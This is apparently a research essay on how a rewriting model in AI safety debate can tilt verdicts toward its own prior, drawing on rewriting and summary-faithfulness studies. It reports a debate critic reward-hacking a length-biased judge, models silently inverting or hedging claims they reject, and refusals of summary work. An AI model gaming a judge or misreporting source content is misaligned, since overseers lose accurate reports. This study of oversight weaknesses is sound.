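# How a neutral rewriting model can favour one side of a debate

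## What the rewriter does and what counts as favouring a side

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone. Two systems argue for competing answers, each attacks the other's case, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, laid it out as a game:

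1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each of them to raise its own chance of winning.

The method rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to be able to assess the last point on which the debaters still disagree, without surveying every possible destination.

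Experiments give this some support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged debates about short stories that they could not read. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the results for AI judges were mixed and sometimes negative.

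### Why anyone would restate the arguments

A debate is pointless unless the judge is open to persuasion, but the judge should respond to the case and not to the advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) describe the same tension in courts, where a judge is bad if they never change their mind or if they always side with the most convincing lawyer.

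Real judges fall short of this. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and length, taken together, move human judges toward whichever side uses them. AI judges have weaknesses of their own, including a preference for formatted text over plain prose, which *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured.

Training makes this worse, because a debater rewarded for winning will learn whatever tactics win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to attack the solutions as a critic, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs the critic's attacks grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words or fewer fixed that but left the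 critic too little room to explain itself, and Kenton and colleagues call for less restrictive remedies.

One simple remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style, as the judge's instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) do. But the judge still reads the rhetoric and has to notice its influence to resist it. A more thorough remedy is to have a rewriter remove the rhetoric before the judge reads anything. The rewriter is a third model, trusted by its operators, that restates both debaters' arguments in the same plain style. It has no vote and no stake in the result. If it works, the arguments of a long-winded debater and a terse one differ only in substance by the time the judge reads them.

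Researchers already use a similar step in grading. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that an AI judge had marked very inaccurately, rewrote each in a standard format while keeping its logic, and had the judge mark them again. In 88.9% of cases, the marks were still very inaccurate. The judge's difficulty was mostly with the students' reasoning, which a change of format could not fix. Neutral rewriting can therefore only help so much even when it works as intended, but the concern here is what happens when it goes wrong.

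### Tilt, and two things that resemble it

A rewriter's prior is whatever it treats as likely, normal or right before it reads an argument. It includes beliefs about facts and expectations about how a sensible argument sounds and which considerations should come first. The beliefs about facts are fairly easy to measure. Carro and colleagues asked their judges, before any debate began, which of two statements was correct and how confident they were. An operator could ask a rewriter the same questions.

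Tilt is a change in the relative strength of the two sides, caused by rewriting, in the direction of the rewriter's prior. A change that strengthens or weakens both sides equally, or that favours the side opposite the prior, does not count as tilt.

Rewriting can do a good deal of damage without any tilt. A clumsy rewriter might drop a figure from one debater's case in one debate and garble the other debater's example in the next. The judge gets worse information and will make more mistakes, but over many debates the mistakes fall on both sides equally. Nobody could tell this kind of accident from tilt in a single debate, because the difference only appears across many.

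The rewriter could instead turn bold claims on both sides into moderate ones, weakening both cases by the same proportion. This is called compression. If it halves the strength of each case, it also halves the stronger side's lead, which is a real loss, but the same side stays ahead.

A formula from Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, makes the difference between compression and tilt easy to see. They use it to model posts that pass through an AI system on a social network. Give each text a stance score, a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) for the position it expresses. If the original scores x, the rewritten text scores

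f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original position that survives, and ν is the neutral point, the one score that passes through unchanged. Take two opposing texts that score 0.1 and 0.9, and let m be 0.8. With the neutral point at 0.5, the rewritten texts score 0.18 and 0.82. Each has moved 0.08 toward the middle, and the balance between them is what it was. Now put the neutral point at 0.7. The texts come out at 0.22 and 0.86, so the opposing text has given up 0.12 and the supporting text only 0.04. Both got milder, and a reader who looked at either one alone would see a modest softening. The tilt is in the difference. (A stance score measures what position a text takes, which is not quite the same as how good its argument is, so this is an illustration and not a full model of a debate.)

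Tilt toward the rewriter's prior, even a well-informed one, does the most damage on the questions debate is supposed to help with. These are questions that are too hard for the trusted models, and where a stronger debater has found that the obvious answer is wrong. On ordinary questions the tilt may be harmless, and if the rewriter is right about most questions, it would make the judge right more often. But if the supervisors could rely on the rewriter's opinion, they could ask the rewriter and skip the debate.

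One reason to worry more about a prior in the rewriter than about the same prior in a judge is that adding more judges doesn't correct it. Irving and colleagues feared that human judges would evaluate arguments by their prior beliefs, and one of their remedies was a majority vote of several judges. A vote helps when the judges err in different ways, but if the rewriter tilts the text, all the judges read the same tilted version.

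### An invented pair of arguments

Take the question of which planet is nearest to Earth, averaged over time. The correct answer is Mercury, though Venus is the answer most people give and the answer on many reference sites. Stockman, Monroe and Cordner (2019), in *Venus is not Earth’s closest neighbor*, averaged the distances over whole orbits and got 1.04 astronomical units for Mercury and 1.14 for Venus (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun). They then simulated 10,000 years of planetary motion, and the simulated distances matched those from their method to within 1%. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Venus Is Not the Earth's Closest Planetary Neighbor* corrects their printed formula and gets the same two averages.

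Imagine that one debater argues for Mercury:

> Mercury is the nearest planet to Earth on average. Venus comes closer than any other planet, to 0.28 astronomical units, but it is on the far side of the Sun just as often, up to 1.72 units away. Mercury stays near the Sun, so it never gets nearly as far from us. Averaged over time, Mercury is 1.04 units away and Venus is 1.14.

The other argues for Venus:

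> Venus is the nearest planet to Earth on average. It orbits 0.72 units from the Sun and Earth orbits at 1, a difference of 0.28. For Mercury, at 0.39, the difference is 0.61. No other planet comes as close to us as Venus, and reference works name it as our nearest neighbour.

The mistake in the case for Venus is to treat the difference between the two orbits' radii as the average distance, when it is the distance at closest approach. The remark about the far side of the Sun in the case for Mercury corrects this. A careful judge who reads both cases has enough information to decide correctly, though Venus's intuitive appeal could keep the decision close.

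Now a rewriter whose prior is Venus restates the two in a common style. The case for Mercury becomes:

> Some calculations suggest that Mercury may be the nearest planet to Earth on average. Venus comes closer than any other planet, at 0.28 astronomical units, but its distance varies considerably, while Mercury's varies less. Mercury's average distance is 1.04 units and Venus's is 1.14. The case for Mercury therefore depends on measuring nearness by long-run average rather than closest approach.

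And the case for Venus:

> Venus is Earth's nearest planetary neighbour. It orbits 0.72 units from the Sun and Earth orbits at 1, so their orbits are only 0.28 units apart. Mercury orbits at 0.39, so its orbit is 0.61 units from Earth's, more than twice as far. Standard reference works confirm that no other planet comes as close to Earth.

In the new pair, the case for Mercury reads like a technicality, while the case for Venus reads like common knowledge with the reasoning included. No sentence in either is false, and an editor who checked each one against its original would probably approve them all. The changes take three forms.

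| In the original | In the rewritten version | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury "is the nearest planet" | "Some calculations suggest that Mercury may be" | Smoothing |
| Venus is often on the far side of the Sun, up to 1.72 units away | "its distance varies considerably" | Uneven clarity |
| Mercury averages 1.04 units, Venus 1.14 | "The two averages come to 1.04 and 1.14" | Uneven clarity |
| The differences are 0.28 and 0.61 | "more than twice as far" | Uneven clarity |
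| The question itself asks for an average | Mercury's case "depends on using a long-run average" | Imposed framing |
| Venus is nearest "on average" | "Earth's nearest planetary neighbour" | Imposed framing |

Smoothing replaces an unusual claim with a weaker, hedged or more conventional one. The rewriter hedged the claim about Mercury but not the claim about Venus, which is wrong. The Mercury claim is surprising, and hedging surprising claims is a reasonable editorial habit. Adding "may" to both claims would have been compression.

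Uneven clarity makes one side's argument easier to follow than the other's. Here the rewrite reduces the step that explains why Mercury wins to a vague remark about variation, and leaves the reader to work out which average belongs to which planet, but it adds a helpful comparison to the arithmetic for Venus.

Imposed framing recasts an argument in terms, emphasis or criteria that its author did not choose. It is probably the most damaging change here. The debater for Mercury used the average because the question asked for it, but the rewritten version makes the average look like that debater's own choice of measure. The debater for Venus had made a false claim about averages. The rewriter dropped two words from it, which turned it into the kind of statement that is true of closest approach and removed the mistake that the judge was supposed to catch.

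The example is made up, but models do make changes of this kind. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to summarise documents, including ones whose central claim the models reject, and categorised the results. Their hedging category, where "confirmed" in the source becomes "claims" in the summary, is close to smoothing. Interpretive reframing, where the model recasts a sincere report as fiction, satire or a hypothetical, is close to an extreme form of imposed framing. Other categories cover evaluative words that the source never used, such as "debunked", and silent inversion, where the summary reports the opposite of the source with no sign of the change. Uneven clarity has no obvious counterpart on their list, perhaps because it only appears when two texts are compared and they examined one at a time.

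### What the evidence has to settle

One can easily construct an example in which a rewriter favours one side of a debate. Whether rewriters do this in a way that matters depends on two factual questions.

Whether a rewriter favours a side depends partly on how regularly its changes push in the same direction. If rewriters push toward their priors only slightly more often than away from them, what looks like tilt is mostly noise. Regularity matters even more in training than in any single verdict. Kenton and colleagues computed rewards by polling the judge eight times on each debate, so a debater who got six of the eight votes received a reward of 0.75. With this scheme, a tilt that shifts a single vote changes the reward even when the winner stays the same. Over thousands of debates, the debaters learn that conclusions that fit the rewriter's priors earn higher rewards than conclusions that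 don't. Errors in random directions have much less effect on what they learn.

The size of the movement should be compared with the margin of a close debate, one in which a judge reading the original texts would be nearly indifferent. Some experiments record the judge's confidence. Michael and colleagues had judges state a probability for each answer after every round, and the judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives a winner and a confidence between 50% and 100%. Suppose a judge reading the original arguments about the planets would give Mercury 52%, and rewriting moves the judge against Mercury by 0.2 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Mercury falls to 47%, and the verdict flips. If the judge had started at 85%, the same movement would have left Mercury at about 82%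 and the verdict unchanged.

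## Theory: why rewriting pulls text toward what the model expects

To restate an argument, a rewriter has to work out what the author meant, and the text alone doesn't always make that clear. Someone who reads "Mercury is the planet nearest to Earth" in a hurried email may well conclude that the writer meant the Sun, since that is what people usually say about Mercury. If they then restate the message in their own words, they will say that Mercury is the planet nearest to the Sun.

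Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can quantify this. Suppose the reader thinks that 90% of people who write such a sentence mean the Sun, that 10% mean Earth, and that 5% of writers put down the wrong one by accident. If the sentence names Earth, the chance that it is a slip is 32%. If it names the Sun, the chance is 0.6%. The reader assumes the same rate of slips for both groups of writers, yet the unexpected sentence is more than fifty times as likely to be judged a slip. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) uses the same calculation to model people learning a language, and suggests thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence someone needs before adopting a hypothesis.

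Positions on a contested question come in degrees, so there the guess is usually a compromise. Say a rewriter expects authors' positions to cluster around some value ν, and expects authors to express those positions imperfectly. Its best estimate of what an author meant is a weighted average of the text's position and ν. If both kinds of scatter follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the weight on the text is

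m = P / (P + N)

where P is the variance of the positions that the rewriter expects, and N is the variance of the errors that authors make in expressing them. The estimate is m·x + (1 − m)·ν, which is the formula that Tsirtsis and colleagues use for AI-edited posts. They adopt it because it is easy to analyse, and for their simulations they switch to curves fitted to real edits. The derivation gives a reason to expect something like it, and it also implies when the pull should be strong. The weight on the text falls when the text is vague, which raises N, or when the rewriter expects nearly everyone to hold the same view, which lowers P.

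If a rewriter's prior matches the authors it reads, relying on that prior will bring its estimates closer, on average, to what they meant than a literal reading would. But a debater arguing for a surprising answer is not a typical author, and probably means exactly what the text says.

### Equal treatment, unequal losses

Suppose m is 0.8 and ν is 0.6, so the rewriter keeps most of each position and leans only slightly to one side. Two opposing arguments start at 0.2 and 0.8, equally far from the middle of the scale.

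| Original position | Rewritten position | Distance from the middle, before | Distance from the middle, after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The rewriter's instructions don't treat the two sides differently. It applied the same rule to both texts, but the argument it predicted less well lost twice as much.

Compression multiplies the distance between the two texts by m, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.48 regardless of ν. Tilt moves their midpoint from 0.5 to 0.52, a shift equal to (1 − m) times the distance from the old midpoint to ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues derive the same expression for the average shift across all the users of a network. If m were 0.95 and ν still 0.6, the midpoint would move by only 0.005.

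ν describes the model's edits and may differ from the opinion the model gives when asked. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between models' stated opinions and the direction of their edits. The formula also describes smoothing much better than it describes uneven clarity or imposed framing. In the invented debate about the planets, the rewriter added a helpful comparison to the case for Venus and removed its mistake. These changes make the text more convincing without changing its position.

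### What repetition does to a small pull

Each further pass through the same rewriter shrinks the remaining distance from ν. After ten rounds with m at 0.8, 11% of the original distance is left. The argument that started at 0.2 is then at 0.56, and the opposing argument is at 0.62.

Griffiths and Kalish proved a more general result about chains like this, which they studied as a model of how languages change over generations. Each learner in the chain does three things:

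1. It receives data, such as a set of sentences, from the learner before.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each hypothesis about the source of the data is, and picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities.
3. It produces new data from that hypothesis for the next learner.

As the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever data the first learner saw. That data enters the chain only once, while every learner applies the prior. The chain settles at the prior because no other distribution stays the same from one learner to the next. If one learner's hypotheses follow the prior, the data they produce matches, on average, what the next learner expected, so the next learner's hypotheses follow the prior too.

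Suppose a rewriter turns an unusual claim into a conventional one 10% of the time, and a conventional claim into an unusual one 2% of the time. By the formula that Griffiths and Kalish give for the two-language case, the long-run share of conventional claims under repeated rewriting is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 83%. Although each rewrite preserves an unusual claim 90% of the time, a claim that starts out unusual has a 39% chance of being conventional after five rewrites and a 77% chance after twenty.

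The theorem has demanding assumptions. All the learners must share one prior and one way of producing data, and each must accurately know how the others produce it. The learners must also be able to get from any hypothesis to any other, directly or in stages. A chain of perfect copyists breaks that condition and keeps the original text forever. Finally, the learners must pick hypotheses at random in proportion to their probabilities. If they always pick the most probable one, the outcome depends on how much information passes between them as well as on the prior. A rewriting model run at a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, may be closer to that case.

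Real learners still seem to behave roughly as predicted. Kalish and colleagues (2007) had people learn a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers, and the chains settled on a relationship that reflected the learners' own biases. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that this was a rising straight line, reached within one to four generations regardless of the starting data. The individual biases don't need to be strong. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which participants learned an artificial language from one another. Each learner had only a weak bias against unpredictable variation, but the variation gradually disappeared as the language passed along the chains.

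It is less certain that any of this applies to language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) acknowledges that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, but still uses iterated learning chains to measure their priors. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites work in which non-Bayesian learners drifted in the same way, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction was enough to cause the drift.

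### Retelling experiments

The most direct test works like the children's game of telephone, in which each player passes on what they heard. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced this experimental design in 1932. Since then, according to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, people retelling stories in chains have favoured negative over positive information, social over nonsocial information, and details that fit a stereotype over details that don't. The review adds that language models show many of the same biases when they summarise the same material.

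Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) compared retellings of stories by people and ChatGPT. According to *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, they recorded how much of each kind of information survived from the originals, and people and ChatGPT both kept negative and stereotype-consistent details. *Humans create more novelty* found instead that emotion stayed stable in its own retellings. Its method also covered what the retellers invented, and it had 1,068 people rate the emotions in the stories. It suggests that retellers may selectively keep negative details and then add new material that restores the emotional balance. Checking a rewritten debate for missing points is therefore not enough, because additions can also shift the balance between the sides.

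In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested how much the drift in such chains depends on the language model and its instructions. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of model, text and instruction, and measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at each step.

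For each property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one, final = I + s·initial. They call the line's fixed point, I / (1 − s), the position of an attractor, and use 1 − s as its strength. The rule for stance has the same form, with m in place of s and ν in place of the attractor. They prefer to speak of attractors partly because the term doesn't assume that models have priors in the sense that people do. They found an attractor in every combination of model, instruction and property. The pull was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing, and when models rephrased texts, the spread of positivity across the texts changed little.

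It's encouraging that the instruction closest to a rewriter's job had the weakest pull. But one pass may not predict what later passes do. The difficulty of a text, for example, stayed about the same after one pass but changed dramatically over many. Since s describes the combined effect of fifty steps, it can't be used as the m of one rewrite. If the same linear rule held at every step, an attractor of strength 0.5 would need a pull of only 1.4% per step. They also didn't measure anything like the strength of an argument.

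Drift may not be steady. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, in a preliminary chain of 50 agents, the story passed unchanged through some stretches and changed in others. An operator who checked a rewriter on only a few texts could easily miss the changes.

Two experiments from 2025 tested rewording itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase human-written texts for 15 rounds. The versions soon began to alternate between two similar forms. One example is a sentence defending the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, because it stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, that phrase had become "dominating the minority", which makes the same argument less forcefully.

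The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues asked for polishing or clarification, which are close to what a debate rewriter does, and when they alternated between four models. With each round, the text became easier for a model that hadn't written it to predict, and they conclude that the models tend towards the same forms. If so, adding a second rewriter from another company may not cancel the first one's tendencies. Their procedure probably exaggerates the effect, because at each round they kept the most probable of ten candidate paraphrases. The models with the strongest cycles also tended to preserve meaning better, so a text can settle into the wording a model tends to produce without its claims changing much.

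The errors in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) look more like accumulating accidents than a pull toward what the model expects. The researchers mostly had models translate texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a story about a lorry driver who was fined after his load damaged a passing car became one about a small car that received compensation after a rock hit it. When the researchers asked for rephrasing that preserved the full meaning, 30 news articles still lost accuracy, and the loss hadn't clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

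Mohamed and colleagues reduced the damage in the translation chains with stricter instructions, which preserved more of the facts, and with a temperature near zero, at which accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held. Their models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and all the models in these chains are older than those an operator would use today. Newer models may well copy more faithfully, but that would slow the drift without changing its direction.

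### Where the pull comes from

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in internet text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that this training should leave traces in everything the model does afterwards. It predicts that a model will be sensitive to the probability of its output, and to a lesser extent its input, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant because there is only one right answer.

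*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested the prediction on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. In one task, o1 decoded messages written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. The procedure is the same whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a strange one, but o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answers were the most probable and 47% when they were the least probable. It also tended to use more text to work out improbable answers, which suggests that they were harder for it.

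A rewriter faces a similar problem when a debater makes a claim that people rarely make, because the faithful restatement is improbable text and more probable restatements are available. The comparison with ciphers is imperfect. A rewriter can copy the original wording, whereas a model decoding a cipher has to recover it. Low accuracy on strange messages also doesn't prove that the wrong answers were more ordinary ones. Still, if a model has trouble producing an unlikely sentence when only one answer is correct, it would be surprising if it had none when asked to choose its own words.

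Preference training probably adds to the pull. At this later stage, people rate or compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people like familiar text for its own sake. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that raters had scored as equally correct, and compared the ratings for overall helpfulness with how probable each response was under a model without preference training (a base model). The more typical responses tended to get the higher ratings. In their model of the reward,

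reward = true usefulness + α · log(probability under the base model)

they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no preference for typical text. A typical response may also be a clearer one, so some of α could be a reward for clarity. For a debate the distinction hardly matters, because the training favours conventional text either way.

The mathematics of preference training then turns a mild preference into a strong one. Training balances the reward against a penalty for departing from the base model, and β is the weight on that penalty. Among responses that are equally useful, *Verbalized Sampling* derives that the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power

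γ = 1 + α/β

which is greater than 1 whenever α is positive. Suppose the base model is twice as likely to write "some calculations suggest that Mercury may be nearest" as "Mercury is nearest", and raters think the two are equally good. If γ is 3, the trained model is eight times as likely to write the hedged version. It would hedge 89% of the time, where the base model would have hedged 67% of the time. Real values of γ depend on β, which varies between training runs.

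Whether a rewriter's changes add up to a tilt depends on how regular they are. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case of regularity. Given prompts that call for an even spread over several options, models picked the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the model's internal scores favoured that option by odds of over a million to one. The paper traces this behaviour to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Choosing among options is much simpler than rewriting an argument, but a rewriter also has to choose among many acceptable wordings, and it may choose the same kind every time.

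The pull toward typical text favours one side only when the other side's case is less typical. If both debaters make ordinary arguments for ordinary answers, the pull should weaken them about equally. The tie-breaking argument applies only to versions that raters consider equally good, so training that rewarded fidelity heavily enough could outweigh that effect. Only experiments can show whether preference training in practice makes models less faithful to claims they reject.

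### One rewrite, or one every turn

Theory gives the direction of the pull but not its size. It doesn't fix the values of m and ν, and the theorem about chains describes where repeated rewriting ends up, while a debate rewriter may handle each argument only once. The derivation of m suggests that a clear text and a strict instruction should keep the pull small, but it doesn't determine whether m is 0.8 or 0.99. If ν is 0.6, the midpoint moves by 0.02 when m is 0.8 and by 0.001 when m is 0.99.

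Theory doesn't settle what happens in debates with several turns either. If the debaters reply to each other's original words and the rewriter restates the whole transcript at the end, each turn is rewritten only once and distortions don't compound. But if they reply to rewritten turns, a distortion in the first turn can affect every later one. The retelling experiments are a poor guide to what happens then, because the original author has no chance to respond in them, whereas a debater can object that the rewritten version isn't what they said.

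The network model of Tsirtsis and colleagues comes closer. In it, people repeatedly adjust their opinions to what they hear from others through an AI system, but each person gives some fixed weight, λ, to the opinion they started with. If λ is the same for everyone and influence is suitably balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion is the one-off shift multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

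With m at 0.8, the multiplier is 3.2 when λ is 0.1, 0.8 when λ is 0.5, and 0.1 when λ is 0.9. In the simulations on real networks, the final shift reached 8.9 times the one-off shift. Debaters have a strong incentive to stick to their answers, which corresponds to a high λ, so under this model the shift should compound very little.

The model leaves out what a debater loses by sticking to an answer, though. In the rewritten debate about the planets, Mercury's case seemed to depend on a peculiar choice of measure. The debater for Venus could attack that choice in the next turn, and the debater for Mercury would have to point out that the question itself asked for an average. Under a tight word limit, that correction takes up space the debater needed to explain why Venus spends so much time on the far side of the Sun. The correction also has to go through the same rewriter.

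## Experiments that vary only whether the model believes the claim

To test whether a model's prior changes what it writes, an experimenter can give it two versions of a document that are identical except that one contains a claim the model accepts and the other contains a claim it rejects. Any difference between the outputs must then come from the claim.

Zahraei and colleagues built 940 such pairs. Each document is a template of about 264 words that reports the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, with the claim inserted in three places. In one pair, the first document says the study found that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the second says it found that the Sun orbits the Earth. The researchers made the documents look credible so that a model would have no reason to doubt them except the claim itself.

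The claims in 386 pairs concern safety, meaning health misinformation, pseudoscience and social stereotypes. Another 248 pairs concern plain facts and mathematics. The other 306 concern subjective or unsettled matters, such as whether the multiverse is proper science. The researchers expected models to have no confident beliefs about this last group.

They asked 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models, some from partway through training) to summarise each document in one sentence. A separate model, Qwen-2.5 32B, then sorted the summaries into eight types. The examples in this table are invented summaries of a document that says a study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth.

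| Type of output | What the summary might look like | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Yes |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same sentence, then a separate note that astronomers disagree | Yes |
| Hedging | "A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." | No |
| Editorial labelling | "A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth." | No |
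| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the reverse is true." | No |
| Interpretive reframing | "This satirical text imagines a study about the Sun." | No |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | No |
| Silent inversion | "A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." | No |

The FaithGap is the percentage of faithful summaries when the model agrees with the claim, minus the percentage when it disagrees. A model that always inserted the word "claims" would score low in both cases and have a gap of zero, so the measure distinguishes favouring one side from the general effects of compression.

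### How large and how regular the gap is

All 22 checkpoints faithfully reported a larger share of the claims they accepted than of the claims they rejected. The smallest gap was 3.8 points, for a version of the open model Tulu-3 8B without safety training. The largest was 32.3 points, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully reported 99.0% of the claims it accepted and 66.7% of the claims it rejected. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 99.1% and 78.6%. Larger models in the same family usually had larger gaps. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, had a gap of 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points with 70 billion.

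When the models with large gaps were faithful to only one document of a pair, it was almost always the one whose claim they accepted. This was true in 311 of 318 such cases for Claude and 201 of 209 for GPT-4o. Even the checkpoint with the smallest gap favoured the accepted claim in 70 of 105 cases, whereas random errors would have split about evenly.

The gap depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the checkpoints, it was 30.7 points for safety topics, 16.8 for plain facts and mathematics, and −0.4 for subjective claims, where every model was within five points of zero. A model apparently needs a fairly confident belief before it alters what a source says.

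Models also fail in very different ways, which a single number doesn't show. Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the safety documents whose claims it rejected, and refusals make up more than half of all its unfaithful outputs. An operator would notice these refusals. After preference training, Tulu-3 70B reversed the claims in 46.9% of the same documents, which nobody could detect from the summary alone.

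### What preference training adds

Researchers can test whether preference training makes models less faithful to claims they reject by using Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, two families of open models whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example responses. The second is preference training, done here by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The final stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

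| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after preference optimisation | Gap after the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during preference optimisation in all four models, and the final stage did little to reduce it. The kind of failure also changed. On the safety documents whose claims Tulu-3 70B rejected, its share of faithful rewrites fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

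Safety training, which teaches models not to spread harmful claims, explains part of the gap on safety topics and none of the gap on plain facts and mathematics. Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models with and without the safety data. After preference optimisation, removing that data cut the gap on safety topics from 40.4 points to 32.9, but increased the gap on plain facts and mathematics from 20.8 to 25.0.

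They also examined a reward model, which scores responses during training as a stand-in for human raters. For false claims about plain facts, it scored the unfaithful response above the faithful one in 77% of pairs. For mathematics it usually scored the faithful response higher, and for subjective claims it nearly always did. Raters' preference for typical text may contribute to the first result, because a true statement of a familiar fact is more typical than a false one. The researchers don't claim to know whether the training method or the preference data causes the gap.

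Different training data narrowed the gap, whatever its cause. The researchers retrained Tulu-3 8B from the supervised checkpoint on 1,119 preference pairs in which the better response was a faithful summary of a claim the model rejected, and the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. They didn't measure whether the retraining damaged the model's safety or its other abilities.

### Reasoning first and stricter instructions

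When Zahraei and colleagues told models to think step by step about what the document claimed before writing, the gap grew in 17 of the 22 checkpoints. Llama 3.1 70B's gap rose from 26.1 points to 40.7. Claude's gap barely changed, but only because it became less faithful to both kinds of document. It faithfully reported 42.4% of the claims it accepted and 10.3% of those it rejected, often after arguing that the document was fabricated or satirical. It also treated true claims as suspect when they sounded surprising, which would put a debater with a surprising but correct answer at a disadvantage.

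However, when the researchers tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, reasoning reduced the average rate of unfaithful summaries from 40.9% to 30.5%. This may be because an ordinary post looks less like a trick than a polished announcement of an absurd finding does.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to be faithful. The researchers added an instruction to report only what the document states, without the model's own knowledge, opinion or judgment. Operators would probably give a debate rewriter something very similar, so these results may be more relevant than the headline gaps. Faithful reporting of rejected claims changed as follows in five of the fifteen models they tested:

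| Model | Ordinary instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% |

This nearly solves the problem for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Even if they reported every accepted claim perfectly, their remaining gaps would be at most 3.0 and 3.9 points. But four of the fifteen models got worse. Before the instruction, Google's Gemma-3 12B often reported an offensive claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. When the instruction banned disclaimers, the model reported the claims themselves less faithfully.

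The instruction's success with GPT-4o also depended on the task format. In a variant of the experiment, models were asked what the study concluded and again told to report only what was in the document, and GPT-4o's gap was 24.0 points. An operator who tested a strict instruction in one format could therefore be wrong to rely on it in another.

### A much smaller effect, measured twice

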